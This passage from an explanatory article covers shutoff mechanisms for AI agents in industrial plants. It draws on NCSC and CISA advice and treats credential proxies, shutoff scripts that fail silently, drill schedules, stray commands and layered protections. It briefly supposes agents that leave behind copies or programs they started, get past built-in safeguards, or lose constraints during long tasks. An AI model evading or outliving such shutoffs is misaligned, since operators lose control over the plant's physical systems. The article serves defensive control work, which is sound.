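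Expiry also gives little protection if the agent has a permanent credential that it can use to request new temporary ones. A pump system whose clock is behind will accept a credential after it has expired. Turner describes one remedy in the NCSC's advice, a proxy (an intermediary program) that adds credentials to the agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them. Shutting down the proxy cuts the agent off from every system it can reach only through the proxy.

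### How a shutoff stops working without anyone noticing

A software shutoff can stop working when the systems around it change, even though software does not wear out. An engineer may connect the agent to a second pumping station and forget to add it to the shutoff script. An administrator clearing out old permissions may remove the script's right to revoke credentials. If somebody replaces a server but leaves the old one running, the script may send its command to the old one and report success. The agent works normally after each of these changes, so nobody has a reason to check the shutoff.

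The NCSC warns that an agent can also lose important constraints when it compresses its earlier context to save space during a long task. It suggests repeating critical instructions, but advises against relying on instructions alone.

If staff give the agent one new connection a month on average and forget to add one in ten to the shutoff, omissions arise at a rate of λ = 1.2 a year. If a yearly drill (τ = 1) finds and corrects them all, the average probability that at least one connection is missing is

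1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) = 0.42

The approximation λτ/2 is inaccurate here because λτ is not small; it would give 0.60. Monthly drills reduce the probability to about 0.05. Yearly drills reduce it to about 0.06 if staff also check the shutoff after every new connection and catch nine omissions out of ten. Checking after each change is efficient because changes cause these faults. These checks require an up-to-date list of what the agent can reach. CISA and its partners ask for part of this, an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

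### What a full drill has to demonstrate

Pressing the shutoff button and seeing the agent's window close tests only part of the chain. Like an end-to-end test on a tank, a full drill starts at the sensor and ends at the systems the agent can affect:

1. Before anyone touches the shutoff, staff record its settings and list every system the agent can reach.
2. They create a condition that the sensor should detect, such as a harmless attempt to contact a forbidden address.
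3. They measure how long it takes until each system on the list refuses the agent's commands. They check this at the receiving system, because the script may report success wrongly.
4. They look for other copies of the agent and for programs it has started.
5. They account for every command the agent sent before it stopped.
6. They run the plant without the agent, including by hand, for long enough to show that they still can.
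7. They restore the agent's access and confirm that the shutoff is ready to act again.

The fifth step can be the largest. The average number of unfinished commands equals the rate at which the agent sends them multiplied by the average time each takes (Little's law, from queueing theory). An agent that sends 20 commands a minute, each taking 15 minutes on average, has about 300 in progress when the shutoff acts. Staff have to decide whether to cancel each one, reverse it or let it finish.

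Some actions, such as sending an email or releasing water, cannot be reversed. Designers could hold commands for such actions for ten minutes in a queue outside the agent's control, so that the shutoff can delete them. This delay suits an order for spare parts better than an urgent pump adjustment. Other organisations may notice stray commands before the operator does. The NCSC advises making an agent's traffic easy for outsiders to trace, which would help them report it to the right people.

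CISA and its partners recommend testing AI systems on separate test equipment first. A drill there does no harm, but it cannot reveal a wrong permission that exists only in the working plant. Some drills therefore have to take place in the plant, when enough staff are present to take over.

### Separate layers without a clear physical limit

Chemical plants use several layers of protection, such as ordinary controls, an alarm, an interlock and a wall around a tank, because one layer may stop a failure that another misses. The same argument applies to AI agents. The NCSC advises organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, since these can be bypassed, and to add controls outside the model where a failure would be serious. For example, a network rule that blocks a connection does not depend on the model's judgement of whether an action is harmful.

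The main objection is that software hazards rarely have a clear physical limit. A tank overflows at a known level, so an engineer can put a switch just below it. But deleting 10,000 files may be routine cleaning or a disaster, and the command is the same in both cases. A monitor would have to be more complex than a simple rule to distinguish them.

Engineers can partly avoid this difficulty by limiting what the agent can do, without trying to recognise harm. If it can delete no more than 100 files an hour and somebody stops it within three hours, it deletes at most 300. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the recent incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough. A limit like this works before anybody detects anything. But it slows legitimate cleaning and does not protect a single vital file.

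The objection is therefore strong against the sensor and the logic, which have to determine that something is wrong. It is much weaker against the final element, because closing a connection is equally simple whatever the agent was about to send. In a plant, physical limits also still apply. A pressure switch at the waterworks can stop the pumps whether the command came from an agent, an operator or an intruder, so the agent's shutoff should supplement that switch, not replace it.
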